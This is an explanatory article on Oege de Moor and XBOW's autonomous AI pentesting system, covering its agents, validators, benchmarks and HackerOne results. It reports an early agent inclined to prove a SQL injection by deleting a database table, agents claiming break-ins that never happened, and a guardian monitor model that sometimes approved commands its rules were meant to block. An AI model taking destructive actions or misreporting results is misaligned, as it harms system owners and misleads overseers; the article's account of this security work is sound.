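# Oege de Moor on autonomous AI penetration testing and offensive security

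## Who is Oege de Moor, and what did he set out to automate?

Oege de Moor is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who runs XBOW, a company whose AI system attacks software with the owner's permission and reports the flaws it can prove. He was a professor at Oxford for about two decades. While there he founded Semmle, whose code-analysis engine, CodeQL, now belongs to GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site. At GitHub he started the project that became Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers that had 1.8 million paying users by October 2024 (Aftandilian, 2024, *Lessons Learned From Building GitHub Copilot(s)*). In June 2025 XBOW's system reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for reporting security flaws.

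People listen to his views on AI and hacking because of that record. He has worked on automating the search for software flaws since 2006, and he watched a large language model (an AI system trained to continue text) write working code more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, because XBOW sells the defence he recommends.

### Hacking with permission

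A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something its owner did not intend. Suppose a pharmacy's website has a box for searching orders by surname, and the program behind it pastes whatever the visitor types straight into a database command. Someone who types a fragment of database language instead of a surname can change what the command does, and perhaps read every customer's orders. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language most databases use for commands.

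An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability, and so proves that the vulnerability matters. Many apparent flaws don't matter, because another part of the system blocks the attack or the data an attacker could reach is worthless.

A penetration test, or pentest, is a simulated attack on a system, done with the owner's permission to find vulnerabilities before criminals do. In black-box testing, the testers can use only what any outsider can see, in this case the pharmacy's public website. In white-box testing, they also have the source code the programmers wrote and can search it for the careless line. Offensive security is the broader practice of protecting systems by attacking them with permission.

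Companies also invite outsiders to look for vulnerabilities in their systems. A bug bounty programme is a standing offer to pay people who report them, and the payments can be large. Google paid $250,000 for one flaw in its Chrome browser, as Risky Bulletin's *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug* reported in August 2025. A vulnerability disclosure programme accepts the same kind of report, usually without payment. In both cases the company has to triage the reports, which means checking whether each one is valid and how serious it is. A false positive, a report of a vulnerability that is not real, wastes that effort.

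### Too expensive to do often

De Moor thinks the pentest is a good method that companies use far too rarely. In Sequoia Capital's *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, a podcast interview from December 2024, he called offensive security the best current way to secure software. He said a typical pentest costs about $18,000 and companies do one only once or twice a year. Few people have the years of training the work requires. If a programmer adds the careless search box a week after the testers leave, it can sit on the public internet for six months or a year before the next team arrives. Testing by hand after every change would close the gap, but hardly any company would pay for it. At de Moor's figure, a company that changed its website every working day and ordered a pentest each time would spend roughly $4.5 million a year.

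He gave no source for either number, and his hosts were from a venture capital firm that had invested in XBOW. But the argument does not depend much on the exact price, since daily testing at $6,000 a test would still cost $1.5 million.

The other checks that companies have between pentests are a bigger problem for his case. A bounty programme is open all year, and automatic scanners, such as the one Semmle sold, can run after every change. His case therefore depends on what these checks don't do. Bounty hunters look where they like, so the owner cannot count on anyone having tried the new search box. Scanners flag suspicious code without showing that anyone can exploit it. De Moor also told Sequoia Capital that customers buy a pentest partly for peace of mind, to know that a skilled attacker would not easily find something they had missed. A machine that finds some flaws does not give them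 that assurance if a very good human would have found others.

### Semmle, and code as a database

De Moor worked on programming languages before he turned to security. According to his biography for the International Conference on Software Engineering, he was a professor at Oxford from 1994 to 2014, specializing in programming languages and tools. He began with the mathematical foundations and later started a research group on programming tools because he wanted to get back to coding. During a sabbatical he worked at Microsoft with Charles Simonyi, the original creator of Word and Excel. There, according to Dark Reading's *Oege de Moor*, he became interested in how the growing complexity of software makes vulnerabilities and other bugs hard to find. He founded Semmle in Oxford in December 2006 and for some years did both jobs. He told Sequoia Capital that he eventually left the university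 because applied work needs speed, which he thinks comes from small teams with a profit motive.

The technical idea had come out of his research group. In 2006 Elnar Hajiyev, Mathieu Verbaere and de Moor published CodeQuest, a system that treats a program as a database and lets users query it. CodeQL, which descends from that work, does static analysis, which means it looks for flaws in source code without running it. GitHub says people can use it to query code much as they would query a database. The engine first reads the source code and stores facts about it, such as which function calls which and where each value goes next. An analyst then writes a query over those facts.

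Take the pharmacy again. The analyst wants every route by which something a visitor typed reaches a database command unchecked. Four kinds of fact are enough. *Input* marks the places where a visitor's text enters the program, *command* the places where the program sends text to the database, and *check* the places that make text safe. *Step(a, b)* records that the program passes a value directly from place a to place b. In simplified notation, the query is:

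```
reach(a, b)   if  step(a, b) and not check(b)
reach(a, c)   if  reach(a, b) and step(b, c) and not check(c)
report(a, b)  if  input(a) and command(b) and reach(a, b)
```

The first rule covers single-step routes. The second extends any route already found by one step, and because it refers to itself, it covers routes of every length. The third keeps only the routes that begin with a visitor's text and end in a database command. If the surname enters at line 10, passes through line 55 and ends up in a command at line 200, the first rule gives reach(10, 55), the second gives reach(10, 200), and the third reports that pair. If line 55 made the text safe, the route would stop there and the query would report nothing.

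Supporting the self-reference was the hard part. Early query languages for code did not allow it, and full logic programming languages allowed it but were very difficult to make fast enough. CodeQuest used Datalog, a restricted logic language that allows self-reference and still runs efficiently.

Semmle's tools were commercially attractive because an expert could write down an insight once and apply it to any amount of code. Experts were scarce, and de Moor told the interviewer Davis Baer that even the top technology firms found it hard to reach a ratio of one security engineer to 100 programmers. When a coding mistake had caused a security incident, the tools could search for every other instance of it. ICSE lists Microsoft, Google, NASA and Nasdaq among the users. GitHub bought Semmle in September 2019 for an undisclosed sum and built its technology into its Advanced Security product.

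A query like the one above finds a candidate vulnerability, but someone still has to check whether an attack works on the real system. At Semmle, an offensive security team ran the product to find potential vulnerabilities, and its researchers then worked out the exploits by hand. De Moor told Sequoia Capital that even at the time he found this manual work "kind of embarrassing", and that this made XBOW the natural thing to do next. This is a founder's recollection from years later, but it fits his choice of colleagues. Nico Waisman, whom he describes as one of Semmle's star researchers, joined him in creating XBOW.

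### What he did on Copilot

In June 2020, OpenAI gave GitHub, where de Moor worked, early access to its language model GPT-3, a technology that might improvise attacks in a way that database queries cannot. Thomas Dohmke, who later became GitHub's chief executive, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot* that de Moor typed into the model on a video call while everybody else watched, and that the group then wondered whether it could write proper code. By August, after further training on code, a version of the model could solve 92 percent of a set of coding exercises that GitHub's engineers had submitted. The figure was about 52 percent for functions taken from real open-source projects.

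De Moor also tried the model on exercises he used to set in interviews at Oxford. It failed when given one attempt at each, but solved most of them when given a hundred or a thousand, and he concluded that better models would need fewer attempts. The same reasoning applies to hacking, provided there is a way to identify the one attempt in a thousand that worked. XBOW does this with automatic checks it calls validators. But he admits that offensive security was not yet on his list in the summer of 2020.

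XBOW's press releases call de Moor the "creator of GitHub Copilot", and so do his investors, including in Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with XBOW*. GitHub credits more people in its own accounts. In its short history of Copilot, GitHub (2023) tells the story through the researcher Albert Ziegler and several colleagues, and does not mention de Moor. According to Ziegler, the group first built a chatbot for coding questions, then tried putting the model inside the code editor, and dropped the chatbot once they saw how well that worked.

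Others at GitHub place de Moor at the start of Copilot. In *The AI Evolution*, Rodriguez (2023), then GitHub's vice-president of product, said one catalyst for Copilot was an internal paper from August 2020, in which de Moor, Ziegler and others asked whether an automated AI programmer was fact or fiction. De Moor himself mentions a December 2020 memo that sketched the later product. In *Copilots Everywhere* (Dohmke and Yan, 2024), Dohmke identifies de Moor as the leader of GitHub Next, the company's research team, though he is less sure there who was typing on that first call. At GitHub's 2021 annual conference, de Moor was one of two speakers in the session on how Copilot got started, according to the programme in *Welcome to the center of Universe*.

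Others also have a claim to creating Copilot. Ziegler's author biography, in Bookswagon's *Albert Ziegler*, describes him as one of three people who conceived and implemented it. The podcast *What's Beyond GitHub Copilot?* introduces Alex Graveley as its principal engineer and chief architect. OpenAI made Codex, the model behind the technical preview that GitHub (2021) launched on 29 June 2021, and Dohmke adds that Microsoft had teams working on the research and on running the model. Calling de Moor the "creator" is therefore too strong if it suggests he was the only inventor. His own phrase in the 2024 interview, that he had the opportunity to "found the Copilot project", is closer to the evidence, because he started the project, co-wrote the early case for it and led the team.

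### XBOW

De Moor founded XBOW in January 2024. Waisman, who had meanwhile been chief information security officer at the ride-hailing company Lyft, took the same post at XBOW. XBOW's *Leadership* page lists Ziegler as head of AI. The company raised an early $20 million in venture capital, according to SecurityWeek's *Ex-GitHub Engineers Raise $20M to Enhance Pen-Testing with AI-Powered XBOW*. It had 13 people when it announced its first test results.

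To address his complaint about manual pentests, de Moor planned for XBOW to run after every change to a customer's software, so that programmers could fix flaws before release. His speaker biography in RAISE Summit's *Oege de Moor* says it would be irresponsible not to build such a system, because the good guys would fall behind. In late 2024 he was considering a subscription priced by the number of engineers a customer employs. It would include a fixed number of "attack hours", and customers could buy more for a more thorough test. Human pentesters similarly charge for the time they spend looking for flaws.

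On 18 March 2026, XBOW (2026) announced $120 million in Series C financing, a later-stage round of venture capital, at a valuation of more than $1 billion. The investment firms DFJ Growth and Northzone led the round, which brought the total raised to $237 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Autonomous Offensive Security Firm XBOW Raises $120M at $1B+ Valuation*. On 6 May, XBOW (2026) announced another $35 million from Accenture Ventures, Samsung Ventures, Nvidia's venture arm and three others. That took the total past $270 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Autonomous Offensive Security Firm XBOW Raises $35 Million*. As of December 2026, the May investment is the company's latest announced funding.

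Some of the May investors are also customers, and Samsung also resells the product in South Korea, so they have a financial interest in the product they praise in the announcement. XBOW reported more than 100 customers and more than 250 employees at that point. Neither announcement gives revenue or profit, so the billion-dollar figure reflects what investors expect.

XBOW says it earned Google's first $250,000 reward of 2026 for a complete attack on Chrome. One human researcher and a set of AI agents worked together on the attack, which chained three vulnerabilities.

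## How does XBOW find a vulnerability and prove that it is real?

The Chrome attack needed a human researcher alongside the agents, but XBOW's ordinary product has to work without one. A customer names a website and sets the limits, and the product then looks for a way in by itself. It uses agents, which are language models running in a loop. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action.

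### From a web address to an attack

A human decides what to attack. De Moor told Sequoia Capital that his company runs XBOW only in its own cloud so that it can require customers to prove they own the systems they want tested. Customers can also rule out particular actions, which matters more on a live shop than on a test copy. According to *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026), XBOW also enforces the scope at the network level, so staying in scope does not depend on the model following instructions.

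Scope is harder to handle when someone else wrote the rules. For its HackerOne run, XBOW used language models and some manual work to extract the permitted targets from each programme's written policy, as it recounts in *The Road to Top 1*. One programme still threw XBOW out because it banned automatic scanners.

Next, software maps the places where an outsider can send input to the system, and ranks them. HackerOne offered hundreds of thousands of potential targets, so XBOW scored them on signals such as login forms, protective filters and the number of reachable pages. It also compared the text and screenshots of sites to find near-copies, since a flaw in one copy usually exists in the others.

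A coordinating program then splits the test into narrow jobs and gives each to a fresh agent. For the pharmacy described earlier, one job might be to look for SQL injection in the surname box. The agent could send an ordinary surname, then an odd one, compare the resulting pages and follow up on any difference. Its actions are terminal commands, short Python programs or calls to XBOW's own tools. These include a special web browser, because language models struggle to operate the tools that human pentesters use. Ziegler explains in *Agents Built From Alloys* (2025) that XBOW typically ends an attempt after 80 actions. A few more attempts would succeed if they ran longer, but it is more efficient to start a new agent without the old one's mistaken assumptions.

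Unlike older scanners, language models have some grasp of what a website is for. In one of XBOW's tests, the agent had instructions to log in to a medical prescriptions site and try to reach another user's prescriptions, and it succeeded. De Moor's team then removed the instructions and told it only to explore. It found the same flaw, having worked out from the pages that prescriptions should be private.

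Ziegler describes a 48-step attack in which XBOW started from a minor flaw and eventually read a file on the server by getting image software to turn the file's contents into pixel values. He writes that each step was easy but stringing them together was difficult.

### The brilliant teenager

An early version of the system reminded de Moor of an "overeager, super brilliant teenager". When it found a SQL injection, it was inclined to demonstrate the flaw by deleting a database table. A pentester who did this would cause the damage the customer had paid to avoid. In late 2024, XBOW still needed people to supervise its runs for early customers.

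XBOW now uses a second model, the guardian, to check each command before it runs. Ziegler and Knorps explain in *Grok 4.5 Is Powerful. The System Around It Makes It Safe* that the guardian compares each command the attacking agent proposes with XBOW's safety policies, using fixed rules and a model's judgement. If the command is too risky, the guardian blocks it and tells the agent which limit it hit, and the agent makes another plan. XBOW shuts down an agent that keeps trying to cross the limits. Agents running on xAI's Grok 4.5 were blocked at least as often as those running on several other models, but XBOW almost never had to shut one down, because they changed course when told to.

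A model that is better at hacking is not necessarily a better guardian. In spring 2026 XBOW had early access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then open only to selected organisations. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports how well several models judged whether a command was safe, on borderline cases that XBOW's staff had labelled by hand. Mythos Preview got 77.8 percent right, Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 got 81.2 percent, and the small, cheap Haiku 4.5 got 90.1 percent, helped by prompts that XBOW had tuned for it. Mythos Preview tended to apply the rules too literally and approve commands that the rules were meant to prevent. Error rates should be lower on everyday commands than on these deliberately difficult cases, but the scores are a good reason to keep fixed rules in the guardian as well.

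### Why a hundred attempts need a check

The Oxford exercises taught de Moor that a model which fails a problem once may solve it in a hundred tries. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent has a 2 percent chance of breaking into the pharmacy's database in one attempt, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 0.98, and all 100 fail with probability 0.98^100, about 13 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore

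1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87, or 87 percent.

But language models also report successes that never happened. Suppose the agent does this in 10 percent of its failed attempts. Over 100 attempts, the pharmacy can expect two real break-ins and about ten false ones, and someone has to tell them apart. On a large site with 1,000 places to attack, all of them secure, 100 attempts at each would produce 10,000 false reports. Even a check that caught 99 percent of them would let 100 through. Without a very reliable check, the extra attempts would produce so many false reports that the real break-ins would be hard to find.

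When Sequoia Capital's hosts asked de Moor how he deals with hallucinations, he answered that because the system is automated, "you just have to run it many times". Repeated runs catch flaws that a single run misses, but they also produce more invented ones. His remedy for those is the validator, which he described later in the interview.

De Moor said that a customer's defences would probably shut XBOW out before it had made a hundred attempts. XBOW can make that many attempts on open-source software running on its own servers, and it learns from the examples it finds there. At a customer's site, it depends on models that need fewer attempts. If the chance of success per attempt rose from 2 to 20 percent, nine attempts would give the same 87 percent chance of success overall.

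### Validators

Cross-site scripting is a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. Suppose the pharmacy's website repeats whatever a visitor searched for, as in "No orders found for Smith". If the visitor enters a script instead of a surname, and the site puts it into the page unchanged, the browser may run it. When the script comes back in the page, the site has often altered a few characters so that browsers display it as harmless text. An agent that misses the change may conclude that the attack worked, so XBOW's validator opens the page in a separate browser and checks whether the script ran.

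Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an XBOW researcher who used to teach offensive security at New York University, argues for checks like this one that do not rely on a language model, because a second model reading the agent's report could accept the same plausible but false claim. The browser test gives a definite result. Ziegler similarly says that XBOW never lets the agents that suggest a vulnerability confirm it, and leaves that decision to fixed program logic.

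The separation has not always been complete in practice, because some validators use a language model, as XBOW said in its account of the HackerOne run. This is hard to avoid for some flaws. A program can easily confirm that one customer retrieved another's record, but someone or something still has to judge that the record was private. A language model can also be too strict as a judge of findings. Mythos Preview rejected false positives better than many of its predecessors, but it also rejected some real vulnerabilities because the evidence did not formally meet its criteria.

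In 2025 de Moor put XBOW's false-positive rate at 0 to 10 percent, and in March 2026 Ziegler wrote of "zero false positives". Zero is better read as XBOW's goal, given the mixed results in an earlier post. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that after XBOW switched its agent to OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, the false-positive rate for unauthorised file reads fell from 18 percent to zero. For cross-site scripting, however, GPT-5 sometimes produced attacks that the validator wrongly accepted. Even the browser check, the best example of the method, needed repairs when XBOW adopted a more inventive model.

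### Two models in one attempt

If one model fails at a challenge, XBOW can retry the same model, try a different one, or mix two models within a single attempt. Ziegler calls the mixture an alloy. Before each action, XBOW picks one of the two models at random and sends it the whole conversation so far. The conversation does not show which model wrote what, so each model treats the other's earlier moves as its own. Suppose a challenge takes five good ideas, three that Anthropic's Sonnet tends to produce and two that Google's Gemini does. Either model would probably get stuck alone, but together they might finish without any extra model calls.

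Ziegler's team tested this on challenges built from flaws in open-source projects. They packaged them like capture-the-flag exercises, which leave no doubt about success, and allowed 80 actions per attempt. Over the spring of 2025 the solve rate rose from 25 to 40 and then to 55 percent. Better models also came out during those months, so the rise overstates what the alloy did. A fairer comparison gives every combination two runs and counts a challenge as solved if either run succeeds:

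| First run | Second run | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 2.5 | 46.4% |
| Sonnet 4.0 | Sonnet 4.0 | 57.5% |
| Sonnet 4.0 | Gemini 2.5 | 57.2% |
| Alloy of both | Alloy of both | 68.8% |

The alloy's solve rate was about 11 percentage points higher than that of two runs of Sonnet, the better single model. Running Sonnet once and Gemini once was no better than running Sonnet twice, so the gain came from mixing the models within an attempt. Pairs of models from the same company did no better than the average of the two, apparently because they were too alike.

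These results also show how much the 87 percent calculation simplifies. De Moor and Ziegler put the alloy's solve rate at 55 percent. If every challenge had a 55 percent chance of being solved in each run, two independent runs would solve 1 − 0.45², or about 80 percent. The alloy solved 68.8 percent, probably because some challenges are easy for a given system and others are nearly impossible, so a second run often fails where the first did. Even a hundred attempts may fail on a flaw that the models cannot understand.

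### Is most of the magic on top?

De Moor told Sequoia Capital's hosts in 2024 that "most of the magic is, in fact, on top", meaning in what XBOW builds around the language models it uses. He gave the most credit to XBOW's security experts, whose knowledge shapes its tools and the practice challenges it uses to improve the system.

He and Ziegler offered GPT-5 as evidence the following August. OpenAI had found that the model was about as good at hacking as its predecessor, o3, and could not complete even easy simulated network attacks unaided. But inside XBOW, GPT-5 raised the benchmark solve rate from the alloy's 55 percent to 79 percent. It also broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time. In a single run, the GPT-5 agent found 70 percent of the vulnerabilities the older setup found, while the older setup found only 23 percent of those GPT-5 found.

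De Moor and Ziegler concluded that their platform had released an ability hidden in the model. But only the model had changed, so OpenAI deserves at least as much credit for the gain from 55 to 79 percent. Separating the two contributions would require running an old and a new model on the same tasks, each with and without XBOW's system. The comparison here combines XBOW's results on its own tasks with OpenAI's results on different ones.

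They also credit GPT-5 with much of the jump. It could write long, correct sequences of commands that both explored a site and prepared the next step of the attack. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had made XBOW perform worse. An agent using DeepSeek's R1 reasoned for many minutes and concluded that a flaw existed before it had sent the website any requests.

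Newer models have brought further large gains. XBOW now measures what share of known vulnerabilities its agents miss when they use a given model. In *GPT-5.5* (April 2026), Ziegler reported that the agents missed 40 percent with GPT-5, 18 percent with Opus 4.6 and 10 percent with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did better in black-box testing than GPT-5 did with access to the source code.

In XBOW's May evaluation, Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer when both models had the source code. If Opus 4.6's miss rate was still 18 percent, the 42 percent reduction puts Mythos Preview at about 10 percent, level with GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview, which Ziegler called "a brain without a body", was very good at reading code but weaker at validating exploits. Its performance fell further when XBOW took away the live website than when it took away the code, even though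 every flaw in the test was visible in the code.

This is better evidence for de Moor's claim than the GPT-5 result, because here the model stays the same and the setup around it changes. But it shows the value of letting a model interact with a live site, which any competent set of tools allows. It doesn't show that XBOW's tools are better than other people's.

XBOW ran all these tests itself, and the results tend to favor the layer that it sells. Ziegler (2026) explains in *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* that the benchmark consists of open-source programs in which XBOW had already found a vulnerability. A 10 percent miss rate therefore applies only to flaws that XBOW has found at some point, and no one knows the rate for flaws it has never found. The scoring can also mislead. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 works in smaller steps than its predecessor, so it looked weaker when XBOW allowed each model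 a fixed number of actions. It did better than its predecessor when XBOW allowed each the same amount of generated text.

Later evaluations make the ranking even less settled. XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle* reported in July 2026 that Grok 4.5 solved roughly 93 percent of the benchmark, slightly more than Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 within the tested range. In September, XBOW's results for Grok 4.7 were mixed until the company separated them by the software running the model. Grok 4.7 was much better than Grok 4.6 when run inside Build. The surrounding software clearly mattered there, but Build belongs to Grok's developer, xAI, not to XBOW. In November, XBOW concluded that the best model depends on how much the user will spend.

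Outside tests also show that the surrounding software matters. The consultancy Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, software that runs a model and gives it tools, then closed the gap, as Constantin reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026). Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk. De Moor was right that a model alone is a poor guide to what a complete system can do. But if a cheap harness can close that gap, the software built on top of a model may be easier to copy than his answer implied.

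Meanwhile, the models themselves are becoming more skilled. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 59 percent of a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In August 2025, GPT-5 failed OpenAI's easy simulated networks. By December 2026, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026).

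## What did the 2024 test and first place on HackerOne show?

XBOW first compared its system with human pentesters in the summer of 2024, a year before it had GPT-5. De Moor (2024) reported in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* that the company had several pentesting firms write 104 new capture-the-flag challenges based on common website flaws. Because the challenges were new, the answers could not be found online or in training data. XBOW then hired five pentesters from leading firms, in rising order of rank: one junior, two senior, one staff and one principal. They had 40 hours to solve as many challenges as they could. The system attempted the same set without human help.

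XBOW and the principal pentester, Federico Muttis, each solved 85 percent of the challenges. Muttis, who has more than 20 years' experience, said the tie shocked him. The next-best human, the staff pentester, solved 59 percent. Together, the five humans solved 91 challenges, or 87.5 percent, compared with 88 for XBOW alone. Muttis did best on the hardest challenges, with XBOW second, and XBOW beat everyone on the easy and medium ones. De Moor thinks most real vulnerabilities are of the easier kind.

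The "top human pentester" in his title is one man, who solved about 27 more challenges than the next person. Against a different group of five, XBOW might have won easily or lost. Every challenge contained a flaw, so the experiment did not measure how often a tester reports flaws on a website that has none.

XBOW finished in 28 minutes. The humans' 40 hours was a limit on their working time, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the difference in skill. Muttis averaged about 27 minutes for each challenge he solved, and a person works on them mostly one at a time, while software can attack many at once. The 28 minutes is how long a customer would have waited, not a measure of how much computing the run used or what it cost, and de Moor gave neither figure. But waiting time matters for his plan to test software after every change, because a programmer can wait half an hour for a result but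 not a week. Ziegler overstated the comparison in March 2026 when he wrote that XBOW had matched a pentester's 40-hour "assessment". Muttis was solving exercises, and a customer's pentest also involves working out which parts of a system matter.

A high score on the challenges means less in 2026 than it did in 2024. XBOW has since published them, so newer models may have been trained on the solutions. A system that already solves 85 percent also has little room to improve. Ziegler wrote that XBOW's performance more than doubled after the match with Muttis. He must mean on other, harder tasks, because a score of 85 percent cannot double, and he gave no new score on the 104 challenges. XBOW now compares models on flaws in open-source programs instead.

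### First place on HackerOne

De Moor acknowledged that the experiment took place in a controlled setting. XBOW next found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, but it had the source code. Other security researchers asked how it would do in black-box tests of live systems. XBOW could find out on HackerOne, where the companies that receive the reports judge them.

HackerOne awards reputation points for the quantity and complexity of the flaws a hacker reports, according to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* It also scores each flaw's impact from 1 to 50, based on severity and reach. A hacker can therefore rise in the rankings by reporting many modest flaws or fewer serious ones. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that XBOW had risen by reporting many modest flaws, with a score of around 17. CyberScoop calls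 this a reputation score, but it is probably an average impact score, since the leaders would have far more reputation points.

XBOW announced on 24 June 2025 that it ranked first on HackerOne in the United States. TechSpot reported that its reputation was nearly 25 percent higher than the closest human's. In August, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that it had also come first worldwide for the second quarter. He added that XBOW would stop pursuing the ranking and concentrate on testing customers' software before release.

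### What happened to the reports

By the time of the June announcement, XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. It published this breakdown, to which the shares are added here:

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12.5% |
| Triaged, mostly acknowledged but not fixed | 303 | 29.0% |
| New | 33 | 3.2% |
| Pending review | 125 | 12.0% |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 | 19.9% |
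| Informative, with no fix needed | 209 | 20.0% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3.4% |

The outcomes add up to 1,044, about 16 short of XBOW's total.

In the same post, XBOW wrote that the programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue that needed action, but its own figures contradict this. Companies had accepted 433 reports, or 41 percent. Excluding the 158 reports still awaiting a decision raises the share to 49 percent. Duplicates are usually real flaws that someone else reported first, and counting them as correct raises it to 72 percent. The other 28 percent were marked informative or not applicable.

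That 28 percent is not a false-positive rate either, because some reports marked informative described real flaws that the programme's rules excluded, such as flaws in another company's software, and XBOW's own team withdrew most of the reports marked not applicable. De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW had validated every flaw it reported. This may well be true, but even when an attack works, the company that receives the report may have no interest in it and still has to triage it.

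XBOW also gave severity ratings for the reports of the previous 90 days, which it said came from the programme owners: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. A third were high or critical, which is better than the critics' remarks below would suggest. But the ratings cover 885 reports, and only 591 of all XBOW's reports had been accepted or were awaiting a decision. Even if all 16 missing reports had ratings, at least 278 of the rated reports must have been duplicates, informative or not applicable. The figures don't show how many of the 54 critical flaws were both accepted and new to the company.

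XBOW discovered at least one serious flaw that was previously unknown. It was in GlobalProtect, a product from the security company Palo Alto Networks that gives employees remote access to their employer's network, and it affected more than 2,000 machines.

### How autonomous was it?

People built the scoring system that picked out promising targets, and they sorted out some of the programme rules by hand, although XBOW wrote that its system "requires no human input". De Moor told CyberScoop that someone has to give the system a web address and perhaps login details, and then "off it goes". If a task took more than 100 attempts, engineers treated that as a sign that the system needed adjusting. XBOW's security team reviewed each report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools.

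By XBOW's account, the system worked alone in the middle of the job, when it looked for a flaw and built the exploit. That is a considerable achievement, because human pentesters take years to learn this part. But if reviewers held back weak reports during the final review, the acceptance figures measure the system and its reviewers together. XBOW did not say how many reports they held back.

In March 2026, Ziegler wrote that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had concluded that fully autonomous attacks "aren't possible yet", and he disagreed. The report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more careful than that. Briefly's *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks* quotes it: "Fully autonomous end-to-end attacks, however, have not been reported." TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end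 cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes nearly the same words. This statement is about known incidents, so XBOW's authorised tests cannot refute it. The experts also noted at least one real attack in which humans stepped in only at critical decisions.

They also claimed that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences", a line Ziegler quotes. According to Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review*, their reasons were that the models issue irrelevant commands, lose track of what they have done, and fail to recover from simple errors without human help.

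Ziegler replied that these are failures of general-purpose models working alone, and that XBOW uses many fresh agents, so one dead end does not ruin the test. He cited the 48-step attack described earlier and an attack on an encrypted cookie, a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. XBOW completed the cookie attack in 17.5 minutes. Dolan-Gavitt used to teach it as the hardest attack in his two-week cryptography unit, and said he was "shocked" that XBOW managed it alone.

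These examples show that an AI system can complete a long attack, but not that it can do so reliably, because Ziegler gave no success rate for attacks of that length. He also conceded that the experts meant more than a pentest with agreed limits: breaking in, spreading through a network, staying there and stealing data. His forecast that the gap was closing fast has held up better than his reading of the report, given how OpenAI's newest models later did on the AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

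### The critics and the replies

Prins told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. His example was a loophole in a workflow. For instance, the pharmacy might let customers cancel an order after paying with a voucher, then both refund the full price in cash and restore the voucher. The code would run as written, so only someone who understood what the shop intended would see the flaw. XBOW's test on the prescriptions site partly answers this criticism, because the agent worked out for itself that prescriptions should be private. But far more people know that medical records are private than know one shop's refund rules. TechSpot also reported that XBOW still needed explicit guidance on matters such as an industry's privacy rules.

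Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US government, called the types of flaw on XBOW's HackerOne profile "surface material". These included data leaks, cross-site scripting and command injection, in which an attacker gets a server to run commands. De Moor disagreed and promised to publish more complex finds within weeks. The severity ratings support him to some extent, and even a common type of flaw can do great damage in the wrong place.

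Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, a rival bounty platform, said the flaws such tools find vary widely in impact but are all easy to test for and to confirm automatically. XBOW's method more or less guarantees this, because it reports only what its validators can check. Ellis still thought the work valuable, because the internet is full of such flaws. Waisman came close to agreeing when he wrote that XBOW takes over routine work and leaves pentesters free to look for new types of flaw and those specific to one application.

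Others objected to ranking a company against individuals. HackerOne accepted the objection and split its leaderboards. Prins said that XBOW had several people and venture capital behind it, and that many individual hackers use AI too. First place therefore shows what a well-funded team with an automated system could do in one quarter. It is weak evidence that the system is a better hacker than the best individual, because an individual cannot test thousands of sites at once.

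De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW's bounties did not cover the cost of running it, and that he expected computing to get cheaper. Most of the triaged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which usually pay nothing, and XBOW planned to earn its money from customers, so the loss matters less than it seems to. But it does mean that in 2025 XBOW had not shown that its system could find flaws more cheaply than people do.

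### The harder finds of 2026

The strongest evidence for de Moor's reply to Koran came on 19 March 2026, when Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Bing Images, its image search service. MITRE's *Microsoft Bing Images Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) is the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, numbered CVE-2026-32191. The flaw let an outsider run commands on Bing's servers without logging in or needing anyone to click on anything. Microsoft rated its severity 9.8 out of 10.

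Outside records support the find. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-32191* (2026) lists the flaw as confirmed and fixed, with no known use by attackers, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-26364 · Microsoft · Bing Images* (2026) names XBOW. XBOW's *A Shell Is Worth a Thousand Images* adds that Microsoft credited the company with two more flaws of the same severity, which put it in the top ten of Microsoft's bounty ranking.

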